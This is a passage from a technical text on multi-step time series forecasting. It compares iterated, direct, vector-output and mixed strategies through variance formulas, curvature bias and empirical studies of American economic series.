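Adding a second lag to the one-step model removes the whole advantage of direct forecasting, because the fit then gives the correct coefficients, 0 and 0.6. The second lag also improves forecasts at odd horizons, where the one-lag direct model can't help because the latest value carries no information about the values being forecast.

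The direct forecasts in this example also form an implausible path. If the last two observations are both 10, the correct forecasts for the next four steps are 6, 6, 3.6 and 3.6. The direct one-lag forecasts are 0, 6, 0 and 3.6. Each is the best forecast from the latest value alone, but together they suggest an oscillation that the forecaster has no reason to expect.

### The fit matters more than the formula

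The one-lag model could have produced the right two-step forecast by iteration if its slope b were about 0.775, so that b² = 0.6. Fitting the model to two-step errors, an approach similar to Klein's criterion, finds this slope. But the one-step MSE then rises to 1.6 times the series variance, which is much worse than forecasting the mean.

In *When are Direct Multi-step and Iterative Forecasts Identical?*, McElroy (2015) considers a broad class of linear models, including those with trends and seasonal patterns that differencing removes. With the same parameters and an infinite past, a model's h-step formula and its iterated one-step formula give identical forecasts. With a finite past they can differ, but usually very little. McElroy uses "direct" for the model's own h-step formula, usually with parameters fitted to h-step errors, whereas the direct forecasts in the table above come from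 separate regressions. In both cases, large differences between direct and iterated forecasts come from how the forecaster fits the parameters, and they persist in large samples only if the model is misspecified.

McElroy illustrates this with monthly sales of women's clothing in the United States, fitting a seasonal model to data from 1992–2001 and forecasting the next 72 months. With the same parameters, the two formulas never differed by more than 0.0002 on a logarithmic scale where the series runs from about 7.5 to 8.5. Refitting the model to twelve-step errors changed its seasonal parameter from 0.445 to 0.912, so the forecasts drew on a longer stretch of the past. These steadier forecasts did worse over the test period because they adapted less to a new upward drift. McElroy warns against generalising from this case and notes that a different test period can easily reverse the result.

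In calculations that assumed unlimited data and deliberately wrong models, fitting a model to the target horizon usually improved forecasts at that horizon modestly. For two seasonal models, twelve-step MSE fell by roughly 15% to 25%. But at other horizons, the same parameters could perform much worse than parameters fitted one step ahead. McElroy therefore prefers one-step fitting when one set of parameters has to serve many horizons. Using a separate model for each horizon avoids that compromise. McElroy lists two papers by the statistician David Findley, from 1983 and 1985, among the early work on choosing models for several horizons.

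As the sample grows, the direct regression on a given set of lags converges to the linear function of those lags with the lowest h-step MSE. An iterated linear forecast is also a linear function of the same lags, so with unlimited data it can match the direct forecast but never beat it. In linear models, iteration can therefore be more accurate only when the sample is limited.

### The cost when the one-step model is right

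Let the series follow a one-lag autoregression with coefficient φ, and let the forecaster fit the correct model. The estimated slope has a variance of about (1 − φ²)/T. Iterating raises the estimate to the power h, and a small error e in the slope changes φʰ by about hφʰ⁻¹e. The variance of the iterated slope is therefore approximately

h²φ²ʰ⁻²(1 − φ²)/T

The direct slope is practically the sample correlation between values h steps apart. A formula by the statistician M. S. Bartlett gives its variance:

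[(1 + φ²)(1 − φ²ʰ)/(1 − φ²) − 2hφ²ʰ]/T

Somalwar and colleagues derive large-sample errors for the two kinds of forecast, and their results reduce to the same two variances in this case. For φ = 0.9, multiplied by T, they are:

| Horizon | Correct slope | Variance × T, iterated | Variance × T, direct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.900 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| 2 | 0.810 | 0.62 | 0.65 |
| 5 | 0.590 | 2.04 | 2.72 |
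| 10 | 0.349 | 2.85 | 5.94 |
| 20 | 0.122 | 1.39 | 8.79 |

The iterated variance peaks at about ten steps and then falls towards zero, because raising any estimate below 1 to a high power gives a slope near zero. The direct variance keeps rising towards 9.5/T. Even at a horizon where the latest value is almost useless for predicting the outcome, the direct regression has to estimate the slope from the data, and the estimate will usually differ from zero by chance.

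Much of the direct variance comes from the overlap. If the ten-step errors were independent, the variance would be only 0.88/T. The usual standard error assumes independence, so it is too small by a factor of 2.6. An estimate of this slope from 100 overlapping pairs is about as precise as one from 15 independent pairs.

The effect on the forecasts is much smaller than the effect on the slopes. Multiplying a slope's variance by the variance of the series gives the MSE it adds. With 100 observations, this is 0.029 of the series variance for the iterated forecast and 0.059 for the direct one, on top of an irreducible error of 0.878, so the iterated forecast's MSE is about 3% lower. With 1,000 observations, it is about 0.3% lower. In the missing-lag example, iteration had an MSE 56% higher than direct forecasting at two steps, and more data would not have helped.

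Pesaran and colleagues reached a similar conclusion for the same coefficient. They compared horizons of 1 to 12 steps in samples of 50 to 1,000 and found that iteration's advantage was clearest in small samples and at long horizons. They also proved that if the noise is symmetrically distributed, both forecasts are unbiased on average, even though the estimated coefficients are biased. This is because errors in forecasts made from above the mean cancel those in forecasts made from below it. A forecast from one particular starting value can still be biased.

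The gap between the methods also depends on how quickly the influence of past values fades. At ten steps, the variances for the iterated and direct methods are 0.0003/T and 1.7/T when φ = 0.5, but 1.66/T and 1.76/T when φ = 0.99. Somalwar and colleagues prove that the gap closes as φ approaches 1 in a one-variable system. With several variables, the gap can persist because one component may fade slowly while another fades fast.

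They also include a third option, a one-step model trained on the errors of its whole rollout. In large samples, its error lies between those of the other two methods. Ordinary iteration is best when the model is correct, and direct forecasting is best when the forecaster sees only part of the state. The third option may gain very little over ordinary iteration. In the missing-lag example, the MSEs at one and two steps sum to 2.00 times the series variance for ordinary iteration, 1.99 for a one-lag model trained on both steps, and 1.64 for direct forecasting. Somalwar and colleagues found the same two orderings in simulations of a nonlinear system with 300 observations and horizons of 5 to 25 steps.

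### Choosing the lags and the method together

*Multistep Prediction in Autoregressive Processes* (Ing, 2003) compares the large-sample squared errors of iterated and direct forecasts for stationary autoregressions when both methods use the same number of lags. Iteration, which Ing calls the plug-in method, has the smaller error at horizons beyond one step if the models include at least as many lags as the true process. If they include too few, the direct method can have the smaller error.

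Ing's later paper, *Selecting optimal multistep predictors for autoregressive processes of unknown order*, gives examples in which finding the right number of lags and then iterating does not produce the best multi-step forecast.

The missing-lag process shows why. The true one-step model has two lags, but the correct two-step forecast is 0.6yₜ, which needs only one. A direct two-step model with one lag is therefore correct and has a single slope to estimate. In large samples, estimation adds the following to the two-step MSE, in units of the noise variance divided by T:

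| Method | Added error |
|---|---|
| Direct, one lag | 1.00 |
| Iterated, two lags | 1.36 |
| Direct, two lags | 2.00 |

When both methods use two lags, iteration beats direct forecasting, as Ing's theorem implies. But a direct model with one lag beats both two-lag forecasts, because it omits an input that doesn't matter at this horizon, though it matters a great deal at one step.

Ing therefore proposes choosing the number of lags and the method as a pair. *Toward optimal multistep forecasts in non-stationary autoregressions* (2009), by Ing and two colleagues, extends this approach to series with unit roots. The selection uses accumulated prediction errors. The forecaster uses each candidate pair to predict the past values in turn, with only the data available before each one, and adds up the squared errors.

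### Misspecification too small to detect

A forecaster who checked the one-lag model in the missing-lag example would find a correlation of 0.6 between errors two steps apart. With 100 observations, chance alone would produce a correlation of only about 0.2 or less, so the forecaster would see the fault and add a lag. Deciding what to do is harder when a fault is too small to show up clearly in such checks.

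Frank Schorfheide studied this situation in 2005 for vector autoregressions (VARs), which predict several series from the lags of all of them. He assumed that the true process is the forecaster's model plus extra terms that shrink as the sample grows. Gonzalez Casasus (2026) makes the same assumption, writing the extra terms as past noise multiplied by α/√T, where T is the sample size and α measures how wrong the model is. The shrinking is unrealistic, but it keeps squared bias and estimation variance comparable. The bias is proportional to α/√T, so its square shrinks at the rate 1/T, as the estimation variance does. Which method is better therefore depends on α, however large the sample.

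For example, with φ = 0.9 and a horizon of ten steps, the direct slope's variance exceeds the iterated slope's by 3.09/T. Direct forecasting is therefore more accurate only if misspecification shifts the iterated slope by more than the square root of this difference, 1.76/√T. This threshold is 0.18 with 100 observations and 0.056 with 1,000. The correct slope is about 0.35, so with 100 observations the iterated slope can be off by half and still give forecasts about as good as the direct regression's.

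Since α is unknown, the forecaster has to estimate which method has the lower risk. *Misspecification-Robust Shrinkage and Selection for VAR Forecasts and IRFs* (2025) proposes criteria for choosing the method, the number of lags and the amount of shrinkage together. Shrinkage pulls the coefficients toward preset values to reduce their variance.

The case for direct regressions is stronger when the aim is a reliable confidence interval. Economists use them, under the name local projections, to estimate how a shock such as a rise in interest rates affects the economy h months later. *Double Robustness of Local Projections* (Montiel Olea, Plagborg-Møller and colleagues, 2024) compares them with VARs that omit some of the true dynamics. The usual local-projection interval covers the true effect as often as it should, even when the misspecification is large enough that a test would almost certainly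 detect it in large samples. VAR intervals can cover the true effect less often than they should. An estimate with a small variance and an unknown bias can have a low MSE and still give a misleading interval, because the interval doesn't account for the bias.

### Curvature bias

In this section's examples so far, the iterated forecast has been biased only because the one-step model was wrong. But even when a nonlinear model is exact, iterating it without adding noise at each step can miss the conditional mean, by an amount that depends on the function's curvature.

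Let yₜ₊₁ = f(yₜ) + εₜ₊₁, with noise variance σ², and write m for f(yₜ), the correct one-step forecast. The value after that is f(m + εₜ₊₁) + εₜ₊₂. Expanding f around m gives

yₜ₊₂ ≈ f(m) + f′(m)εₜ₊₁ + ½f″(m)εₜ₊₁² + εₜ₊₂

The noise averages to zero and its square averages to σ², so the conditional mean is approximately

f(m) + ½σ²f″(m)

The iterated forecast is f(m) and omits the second term, so it is too high if the function curves downward at m and too low if it curves upward. Ben Taieb and Atiya, who derive this approximation, point out that a sufficiently flexible direct model avoids the bias in large samples.

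If f(y) = 1 − 0.9y², the noise has a standard deviation of 0.3, and the latest value is 0.5, the one-step forecast is 1 − 0.9 × 0.25 = 0.775. Applying f again gives an iterated two-step forecast of 0.459. The second derivative is −1.8 everywhere, so the correction is ½ × 0.09 × (−1.8) = −0.081, and the true mean is 0.378. The expansion is exact here because f is quadratic.

If the noise is normal, the two-step outcome has a variance of 0.278, so the squared bias of 0.0066 adds only 2.4% to the MSE. But the bias can grow quickly as uncertainty builds up. At three steps, the iterated forecast is 0.810 and the true mean is 0.621.

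Errors in a fitted model have a similar effect. If the first forecast varies around the right value across training samples, curvature turns some of that variation into bias at the next step. Ben Taieb and Atiya note that high variance in the one-step model can therefore increase the bias of the iterated forecast, contrary to the usual trade-off between the two.

A direct model removes curvature bias only if it can express the two-step function. In the example, the true two-step mean is

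0.019 + 1.62y² − 0.729y⁴

A direct quadratic model lacks the fourth-power term, while the iterated quadratic has the right shape but is 0.081 too high everywhere. If the latest value is equally likely to lie anywhere between −1 and 1, the average squared bias is 0.0066 for the iterated quadratic and 0.0031 for the best direct quadratic. If the noise standard deviation is 0.2 instead of 0.3, the iterated figure falls to 0.0013 and the direct one stays the same, so iteration is less biased. The two methods have equal average squared bias at a standard deviation of about 0.25. A direct model with a fourth-power term would have no bias in either case, but it would require estimating another coefficient. The forecaster could also keep the one-step model and average many simulated paths with random noise, as a later section describes.

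### Does iteration mean high bias and low variance?

Forecasters often say that iterated forecasts have higher bias and lower variance than direct forecasts. Green and colleagues dispute this in *Epistemic Error Decomposition for Multi-step Time Series Forecasting*. They argue that iterating a linear model need not produce more bias than direct forecasting, that iterating a nonlinear model can produce less, and that iteration can have higher variance.

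Their linear argument concerns models with two lags that forecast two steps ahead. If the one-step coefficients are b₁ and b₂, the iterated two-step coefficients are b₁² + b₂ and b₁b₂. Matching a direct model with coefficients α₁ and α₂ requires b₂ = α₁ − b₁² and therefore b₁³ − α₁b₁ + α₂ = 0. A cubic equation with real coefficients always has a real solution, so for every direct model of this kind, some one-step model gives the same two-step forecasts when iterated.

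Green and colleagues state the conclusion for linear predictors in general, but it fails for models with one lag. Iterating a one-lag model with slope b gives a two-step slope of b², which can't be negative. If yₜ = −0.6yₜ₋₂ + εₜ, the direct two-step slope is −0.6 and the MSE is 0.64 of the series variance. The best iterated one-lag model has a two-step slope of 0 and an MSE equal to the series variance.

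Even with two lags, one-step training may not find a suitable one-step model when one exists. Suppose each value is 0.6 times the value three steps earlier, plus noise, and the forecaster uses two lags. The direct two-step model has coefficients of 0 and 0.6, and its MSE is 0.64 times the series variance. By the cubic equation, iterating a one-step model with coefficients of about −0.843 and −0.711 gives the same two-step forecast. But that model's one-step MSE is 2.2 times the series variance, so one-step training gives coefficients of 0 and 0 instead, and the iterated two-step MSE equals the series variance. The theorem only compares what the two kinds of model can express, so a forecaster who trains on one-step errors can still face a large bias.

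For the nonlinear case, Green and colleagues add a product term, b₃yₜyₜ₋₁, to the two-lag model. Substituting the one-step forecast back into the model gives these two-step coefficients:

| Term | Coefficient |
|---|---|
| yₜ | b₁² + b₂ |
| yₜ₋₁ | b₁b₂ |
| yₜyₜ₋₁ | b₃(b₁ + b₂) |
| yₜ² | b₁b₃ |
| yₜ²yₜ₋₁ | b₃² |

The published version has b₁ + b₂² and 2b₁b₂ in the first two rows. Both are misprints, because the result should match the linear case when b₃ is zero, and with these terms it doesn't. The description of the accompanying experiment repeats the misprints, so it is unclear whether the experiment used the correct values.

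Even after the correction, iteration can fit some processes better, because the iterated model has five terms and a direct model of the original form has only three. But the iterated model still has only three free parameters, so its five coefficients can't vary independently, and the last can never be negative. Which method is less biased therefore depends on the process, as it did in the quadratic example. The experiment's test functions also favoured iteration, because they included the two terms that iteration creates and the direct model lacks. In practice, a forecaster can add terms to a direct model.

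Green and colleagues show that iteration multiplies the one-step estimation variance by a factor that depends on how sensitive the h-step coefficients are to the one-step coefficients. For one lag, this factor is h²φ²ʰ⁻², or about 15 when φ = 0.9 and h = 10. The direct variance is larger, at 31 times the one-step variance by Bartlett's formula. Green and colleagues also give a simplified formula for the direct variance that assumes independent errors. In this example it gives 0.88/T instead of 5.94/T, which would make direct forecasting look less variable than iteration.

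Their test on real data used ETTm1, another series of transformer readings, with 50 lags and a horizon of two steps. Both networks were deliberately limited to a single hidden layer of two units. Over 50 random seeds, the iterated network had lower average errors than the other when training data was plentiful, but its test error varied more from seed to seed at every sample size.

This experiment is weak evidence about the usual choice between iterated and direct forecasts. Green and colleagues trained the iterated network on its two-step rollout, whereas an ordinary one-step model is trained only to predict the next step. Their "direct" network was a vector-output model, which produced both steps at once from the same two hidden units. They measured variance as the spread of the test error across seeds, but estimation variance is the spread of the forecasts across training samples. The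 experiment does suggest that applying a very small network twice can make better use of its limited capacity than using it to produce two outputs at once.

The rule is still unreliable for nonlinear models. Ben Taieb and Atiya had already found that iteration often had the highest variance in their simulations, with mixed results for bias. In their two-step analysis, they attribute the high variance to the error amplification described in the previous section, which is strongest where the fitted function is steep. The rule is more reliable for linear models when both methods use the same lags and the sample is reasonably large. Iteration then has the lower variance, and it has no lasting bias if those lags are sufficient. Otherwise, direct forecasting has a bias no larger than iteration's and usually smaller.

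## Iterated and direct forecasts of economic series compared

Economic series are short, and any simple model of them is probably misspecified, so theory alone cannot show whether iterated or direct forecasts will be more accurate. Marcellino and colleagues tested both methods on 170 series. The largest earlier study they knew of covered only nine American series and had mixed results.

### A test on 170 American series

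The monthly data run from 1959 to 2002. They include 38 series on income, output and sales, 27 on employment, 37 on construction, inventories and orders, 33 on interest rates and asset prices, and 35 on prices, wages and money. Most of the models forecast changes instead of levels. The iterated model predicts one monthly change at a time, and the direct model regresses the total change over the next h months on the same lags.

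Starting in January 1979, Marcellino and colleagues re-estimated every model each month using only data up to that month, then forecast 3, 6, 12 and 24 months ahead. Their only advantage over a forecaster of the time was that their data included later revisions.

They chose the number of lags in four ways: always four, always twelve, or between zero and twelve according to AIC or BIC. Both criteria weigh a model's fit against its number of parameters, but BIC penalises parameters more heavily and so tends to select fewer lags. For each series, they divided the direct forecast's MSE by the iterated forecast's, so a ratio above 1 favours iteration. The average ratios were:

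| Series and lags | 3 months | 6 months | 12 months | 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 170, four lags | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.05 |
| All 170, twelve lags | 1.01 | 1.01 | 1.03 | 1.10 |
| All 170, BIC | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.99 | 1.05 |
| All 170, AIC | 1.00 | 1.01 | 1.02 | 1.09 |
| Prices, wages and money, four lags | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Prices, wages and money, twelve lags | 1.00 | 1.01 | 1.00 | 1.04 |
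| Prices, wages and money, BIC | 0.93 | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.96 |
| Prices, wages and money, AIC | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 1.00 |

At 24 months, direct forecasts were worse on average under all four rules, and for one series in ten their MSE was higher by about 20% or more. For the 135 series outside the prices, wages and money group, the average ratio was at least 1 at every horizon. Direct forecasts did slightly better in the second half of the test period, when the models had more data to learn from, which fits the idea that their main weakness is estimation variance.

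To check whether the ratios could be due to chance, Marcellino and colleagues simulated data for which the iterated models were correct. They fitted an autoregression to each series, used four common factors to reproduce the correlations between the series' errors, and generated 200 artificial datasets. They repeated the comparison on each one. The p-value is the share of artificial datasets whose ratio was lower than that of the real data.

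With four lags, the average ratio at twelve months was 1.00, yet its p-value was below 0.005. If the four-lag models had been correct, the direct forecasts would have done worse than the iterated ones because they have a higher estimation variance. The test therefore shows that the four-lag models are misspecified, but switching to direct forecasts at that horizon would still not improve accuracy on average.

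### Missing lags in prices and wages

For prices, wages and money, direct forecasts with four lags had a 13% lower MSE at twelve months than iterated ones. With twelve lags, this advantage almost disappeared, because the extra lags improved the iterated forecasts more than the direct ones. Relative to the iterated four-lag forecast, the average MSE was 0.87 for direct forecasts with four lags, 0.80 for iterated forecasts with twelve and 0.79 for direct forecasts with twelve. Adding lags therefore reduced the error more than switching to direct forecasts did.

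BIC often left out those lags. Iterated forecasts with lags chosen by BIC had an average MSE of 0.95 on the same scale, compared with 0.83 for AIC. Across all 170 series, iteration with AIC had an average error no higher than that of any other method at every horizon.

Marcellino and colleagues suggest that these series need many lags because they contain large moving-average terms, meaning that each value depends strongly on the previous month's forecast error. They fitted models with such terms to the eight price and wage series for which direct forecasts had improved most on iterated four-lag ones. For the consumer price of clothing, the fitted model is very close to

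πₜ₊₁ − πₜ = εₜ₊₁ − θεₜ, with θ = 0.93

where π is monthly inflation. Only 7% of a surprise in one month's inflation remains in the next month's, much as if the rest had been measurement noise. The forecast for next month is πₜ − θεₜ. Since εₜ is the latest forecast error, πₜ − π̂ₜ, this becomes

π̂ₜ₊₁ = (1 − θ)πₜ + θπ̂ₜ

which is simple exponential smoothing. The weight on each past month is 93% of the weight on the month after it, so the latest four months have only 25% of the total weight and the latest twelve have 58%. For the consumer price of services, θ is 0.76, and the corresponding shares are 67% and 96%. A four-lag autoregression leaves out much of this history.

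### Models with several variables

Marcellino and colleagues also tested 2,000 random pairs of series, forecasting each series from its own lags and its partner's. With twelve lags, the average ratio at 24 months rose from 1.10 to 1.16, probably because the direct regressions had twice as many slopes to estimate.

In *Variable Selection, Estimation and Inference for Multi-period Forecasting Problems*, Pesaran, Pick and Timmermann (2010) used the same 170 series to test models that use data from the whole economy. They summarised each of the five groups by a single factor, the weighted average that captures the most variation in the group. The factor models forecast each series from its own lags and a selection of these factors, with at most two lags of each. The iterated version also has to forecast the factors.

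They estimated every model on only the latest ten or twenty years of data, which makes the effect of sample size visible. Dividing their average direct error by their average iterated error, with AIC choosing the models, gives:

| Inputs and estimation window | 3 months | 6 months | 12 months | 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own lags, 10 years | 1.02 | 1.02 | 1.08 | 1.21 |
| Own lags, 20 years | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.04 | 1.09 |
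| Own lags and factors, 10 years | 1.01 | 1.01 | 1.05 | 1.17 |
| Own lags and factors, 20 years | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.99 | 1.02 |

Doubling the estimation window removed at least half of the direct method's disadvantage. In the factor models, it made direct forecasts slightly more accurate than iterated ones at horizons up to twelve months, apparently because of the price, wage and money series. For those series, the squared bias of the iterated factor forecasts at 24 months was 1.24 times the entire MSE of the benchmark, an iterated autoregression estimated on ten years of data, compared with 0.25 times for the direct forecasts. For the other 135 series, the iterated forecasts had the smaller squared bias, 0.14 compared with 0.22. The two-lag limit probably explains much of the difference between the two groups, since prices and wages need far more lags.

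Outside that group, the factors improved the forecasts, and iterated factor models usually gave the best results. Pesaran and colleagues also tried a method of choosing direct models that accounts for their overlapping errors. With twenty years of data, it lowered the average error of the direct factor forecasts by 1% to 2%.

For most individual series, the differences between methods were too small to distinguish from chance. Iterated autoregressions chosen by AIC were significantly better than other methods without factors for about 5% to 15% of the series at three and six months, and 10% to 20% at longer horizons. They were significantly worse for far fewer series.

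Pesaran and colleagues also simulated a case designed to favour direct forecasts. One factor affects the target series after a month, a second affects the first factor, and a third affects the second. A forecaster who chooses inputs by one-step error is likely to omit the second and third factors, although they affect the target further ahead. With 240 observations and 80% of the target's variance predictable, direct factor forecasts chosen by AIC had a 10% lower MSE than iterated ones at three steps but a 3% higher MSE at twelve. With only 20% predictable, which is closer to the real series, the direct forecasts were worse at every horizon tested. Pesaran and colleagues conclude that direct forecasts win only when misspecification is quite large.

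### Conditional forecasts and the years after 2002

A conditional forecast predicts one variable given an assumed future path for another. Bank regulators use such forecasts in stress tests, for example to estimate losses if unemployment follows a given path. McCracken and McGillicuddy (2017), in *An Empirical Investigation of Direct and Iterated Multistep Conditional Forecasts*, compared two ways of making them. The iterated method starts from a VAR's ordinary forecast and adjusts it for the gap between the assumed path and the path the VAR predicts. The direct method uses a single regression on the lags of both variables and all the assumed future values. McCracken and McGillicuddy note that local projections are a special case of the direct method.

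Either method can forecast better when the model is wrong. In an example adapted from earlier work, a forecaster predicts inflation given next month's interest rate, and the VAR relies on the estimated correlation between surprises in the two variables. If the interest rate has a slope of 0.9 on its previous value and no delayed effect on inflation, and the correlation changes from −0.3 to 0.3 after estimation, the example's formulas give an MSE of 1.27 for the VAR and 1.05 for the direct regression, in units of the noise variance. The change raises the direct regression's error less because its forecast responds only weakly to the interest rate, most of which was already predictable.

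Their main test used 121 monthly American series in 2,000 random pairs, with the actual later values as the assumed path. They also made ordinary, unconditional forecasts, and for 1979–2002 these closely matched the earlier results for pairs of series. They then forecast 2003–2016, first with models estimated on data from 1959 onward and then with data from 1984 onward. The second starting date marks the beginning of the Great Moderation, a period when American output and inflation became less volatile. With twelve lags, the average ratios of direct to iterated MSE were:

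| Series forecast and horizon | 1979–2002 | 2003–2016, data from 1959 | 2003–2016, data from 1984 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prices, wages and money, ordinary, 12 months | 1.03 | 0.89 | 0.79 |
| Prices, wages and money, ordinary, 24 months | 1.02 | 0.86 | 0.69 |
| Prices, wages and money, conditional, 24 months | 1.09 | 0.90 | 0.82 |
| Pairs without such series, ordinary, 24 months | 1.18 | 1.06 | 0.92 |
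| Pairs without such series, conditional, 24 months | 1.18 | 1.07 | 1.06 |

Twelve lags were therefore no longer enough to make iteration competitive for prices and wages. In the last two columns, which cover the same forecast period, the direct method did relatively better with the shorter estimation sample. It should have done relatively worse if sample size were the main influence, so McCracken and McGillicuddy doubt that longer samples explain why direct forecasts had already improved during the 1979–2002 test.

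They checked whether the VARs had become more misspecified, and found fewer signs of misspecification in the Great Moderation data. They suggest instead that the economy had become harder to predict and that simpler direct models performed better under those conditions. As evidence, they compared changes in BIC in three-variable systems. The fit of the direct models improved relative to that of the VARs in 86% of cases for real variables such as output and employment, and in roughly 70% for nominal variables such as prices at 24 months. But direct forecasts gained much more accuracy on the nominal variables, so this explanation fits only part of the pattern.

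The post-2002 evidence is also weaker than the ratios suggest. Fourteen years contain only seven separate 24-month periods, and many of the pairs share the same series. With twelve lags and data from 1984, direct forecasts of prices, wages and money at 24 months were significantly better in only 8.6% of cases, although their average MSE was 31% lower. Neither this study nor the one by Marcellino and colleagues used more than twelve lags. An iterated model with 24 or 36 lags, or with a moving-average term, might have come closer to the accuracy of the direct forecasts.

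### The pandemic and machine learning

The US unemployment rate rose by about ten percentage points in April 2020. If a one-month forecast usually misses by 0.15 points, one ten-point miss adds as much squared error as about 370 years of ordinary months. A comparison that includes 2020 can therefore depend almost entirely on how each method handled a few observations.

Recent studies handle the pandemic in different ways. *MACROCAST* (2026), which tests a pretrained model on American monthly data from August 1999 to December 2024, excludes forecasts for the first half of 2020. *LGB+* (2026), which tests a method based on decision trees, reports results before and after the pandemic separately. The method's one-quarter-ahead error for unemployment was 33% below that of an autoregression in 2007–2019 but 39% above it from 2022 onward. *LGB+* also warns that if the autoregression does badly,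 any model that avoids the worst mistakes will appear to do well. Ratios of direct to iterated error have the same weakness. Both studies compare new models with an autoregression, so their results cannot separate the effect of the model from that of the forecasting strategy.

With tree-based models, the choice of strategy also limits the range of possible forecasts. Goulet Coulombe, Marcellino and Stevanović (2021), in *Can Machine Learning Catch the COVID-19 Recession?*, point out that ordinary regression trees and random forests cannot extrapolate, because they predict averages of past outcomes. Suppose that the largest fall in output in the training data is 2% in one month and 10% over twelve months. A direct forest for the twelve-month change cannot predict a fall of more than 10%. An iterated forest adds up twelve monthly changes, so it could predict a fall of about 24%. That could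 help in an unprecedented recession, but it also makes implausibly extreme forecasts possible.

Some recent claims in favour of direct forecasting are about a different method. *Ensembled Direct Multi-Step forecasting methodology with comparison on macroeconomic and financial data* (2025) favours what it calls direct forecasts, but it produces them by adding earlier forecasts to the training data and refitting the model at each step.

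### Applying the results to other data

The case for iteration in these studies depends heavily on short samples. Even the full 44 years give only 528 monthly observations, whereas three years of hourly electricity demand give about 26,000. With that much data, estimation variance should matter much less and missing lags relatively more. Most of the economic series are also seasonally adjusted, but hourly demand has strong daily and weekly cycles. A short-lag model that misses the weekly cycle could lose far more accuracy than the economic models lost by omitting a few lags.

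Differencing also matters, because bias builds up when a forecaster sums predicted changes to get levels. This bias does not affect a series that already varies around a fixed mean.

The three large comparisons use only linear models, so they don't measure curvature bias or how hard it is to learn the complicated long-range functions of a chaotic system. Their finding that more lags can replace direct forecasting may not carry over to flexible nonlinear models, where each extra input can require much more data.

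The choice of strategy may matter less when the goal is to find useful predictors. *Financial-cycle ratios and medium-term predictions of GDP* (2021) ranked predictors of American output using iterated two-variable VARs, and the top predictors were largely the same as in its other ranking of out-of-sample forecasts.

When a forecaster compares iterated and direct forecasts on new data, one method will often be more accurate at only some horizons, partly by chance. *Multi-Horizon Forecast Comparison* (Quaedvlieg, 2019) proposes tests that consider all the horizons together, which reduces the temptation to pick out the one where a favoured method happens to do better.

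## One model for the whole horizon, and mixed strategies

Direct forecasting fits a separate model for each horizon, although the forecasts for 23 and 24 hours ahead usually depend on the past in nearly the same way. Vector-output forecasting fits a single model to all the horizons, so data on one horizon can improve the forecasts at the others. A forecaster can also group the horizons into blocks and fit one model to each, or correct an iterated forecast with direct models.

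### How vector output works

A vector-output model F takes the latest p values and returns H numbers. Training pairs each run of p consecutive observations with the H values that follow it. For each pair, the loss is the squared error averaged over the horizons:

loss = (1/H) × Σ (yₜ₊ₕ − Fₕ(yₜ, …, yₜ₋ₚ₊₁))², summed over h = 1 to H

where Fₕ is the model's h-th output. No output serves as an input, so forecast errors do not feed back into later forecasts.

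In a neural network, the outputs share hidden units. A network with 24 lags and 10 hidden units has 250 parameters in its hidden layer, and each output adds 11 more. One network with 24 outputs therefore has 514 parameters, while 24 separate networks with one output each have 6,264 in total.

In an ordinary linear regression, each output has its own coefficients, so minimising the average error is the same as minimising the error at each horizon separately. A linear vector-output model and a set of direct regressions therefore give identical forecasts when fitted to the same training pairs. For this reason, Ben Taieb and Atiya describe the strategy as available only for nonlinear models.

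Nearest-neighbour models fall between the vector-output and direct strategies. To forecast h steps ahead, they find the K past stretches most similar to the latest one and average the values h steps after each. A vector-output version uses the same K at every horizon, while a direct version chooses K separately for each.

### Lower variance, sometimes more bias

Ben Taieb and Atiya illustrate the benefit of sharing by counting residuals (training errors) per parameter. Their example is a network with two lags and two hidden units, a series of 50 observations and H = 10. A direct network for the tenth step has 39 residuals for 9 parameters, or 4.3 per parameter. The vector-output network has ten times as many residuals but only four times as many parameters, or 10.8 residuals per parameter. For nearest neighbours, K is the only parameter they count, so the ratio rises tenfold.

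These counts overstate the gain because all 390 residuals come from the same 50 observations. One unusual value can appear as the outcome at ten horizons.

Sharing can also raise bias, because a setting that suits one horizon may not suit another. Suppose that averaging K neighbours gives a variance of 0.2/K and a squared bias of 0.0001K² at a short horizon. At a long horizon, where outcomes are noisier and the function is flatter, suppose they are 0.8/K and 0.00005K². The best K is then 10 at the short horizon and 20 at the long one, while the single K that minimises the average error across both is about 15. At the short horizon, using 15 instead of 10 lowers the variance from 0.020 to 0.013 but raises the squared bias from 0.010 to 0.023, so the total error rises from 0.030 to 0.036.

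The compromise can still be better in practice, because nobody knows the best values in advance. A forecaster with little data might choose K = 5 at the short horizon, which would give a total error of 0.043. Averaging over horizons makes such mistakes less likely.

Errors are usually largest at long horizons, so those horizons tend to dominate the average loss. Dividing the squared error at each horizon by the error of a simple benchmark at that horizon gives the early steps more weight.

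### Why the outputs are not a sample path

Ben Taieb and colleagues say vector output is meant to preserve the dependence between future values, which direct forecasting ignores. However, the loss is a sum of separate squared errors, so the ideal output at each horizon is the conditional mean at that horizon, as in direct forecasting, whether or not the future values are dependent.

Suppose the next two values will be either 1 and 1 or −1 and −1, with equal probability. The best vector forecast is 0 and 0. If the possible outcomes are instead 1 and −1 or −1 and 1, the best forecast is still 0 and 0, although the dependence between the two values is reversed. If a spike of height 10 is equally likely to arrive at step 3 or step 4, the best forecast is 5 at both steps, which matches neither possible path.

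Shared hidden units or neighbours tend to make the forecasts vary more smoothly across horizons, reducing the jumps that separate models can produce. Nearest neighbours with K = 1 returns an actual stretch of the past, including its peaks and troughs, but this increases squared error. Drawing realistic paths with the right probabilities requires a model of the joint distribution, which a later section covers.

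### Ways of mixing the strategies

The table compares the main strategies for a horizon H. Here, s is the block length, which must divide H exactly, and passes are the rounds of prediction that must run one after another.

| Strategy | Inputs | Models | Passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iterated | Latest values, with forecasts replacing observations | 1 | H |
| Direct | Observed values | H | 1 |
| Vector output | Observed values | 1 | 1 |
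| DirRec | Observed values and all earlier forecasts | H | H |
| Direct blocks (DIRMO) | Observed values | H/s | 1 |
| Block-wise iteration (RecMO) | Latest values, with forecasts replacing observations | 1 | H/s |
| Rectify | Iterated part as in the first row; corrections use observed values | H + 1 | H, plus 1 for the corrections |

DirRec, short for direct-recursive, fits a new model for each horizon and gives it the forecasts for all the earlier horizons as extra inputs. With three lags, the model for step 24 has 26 inputs, so it needs either plenty of data or a way to discard some inputs.

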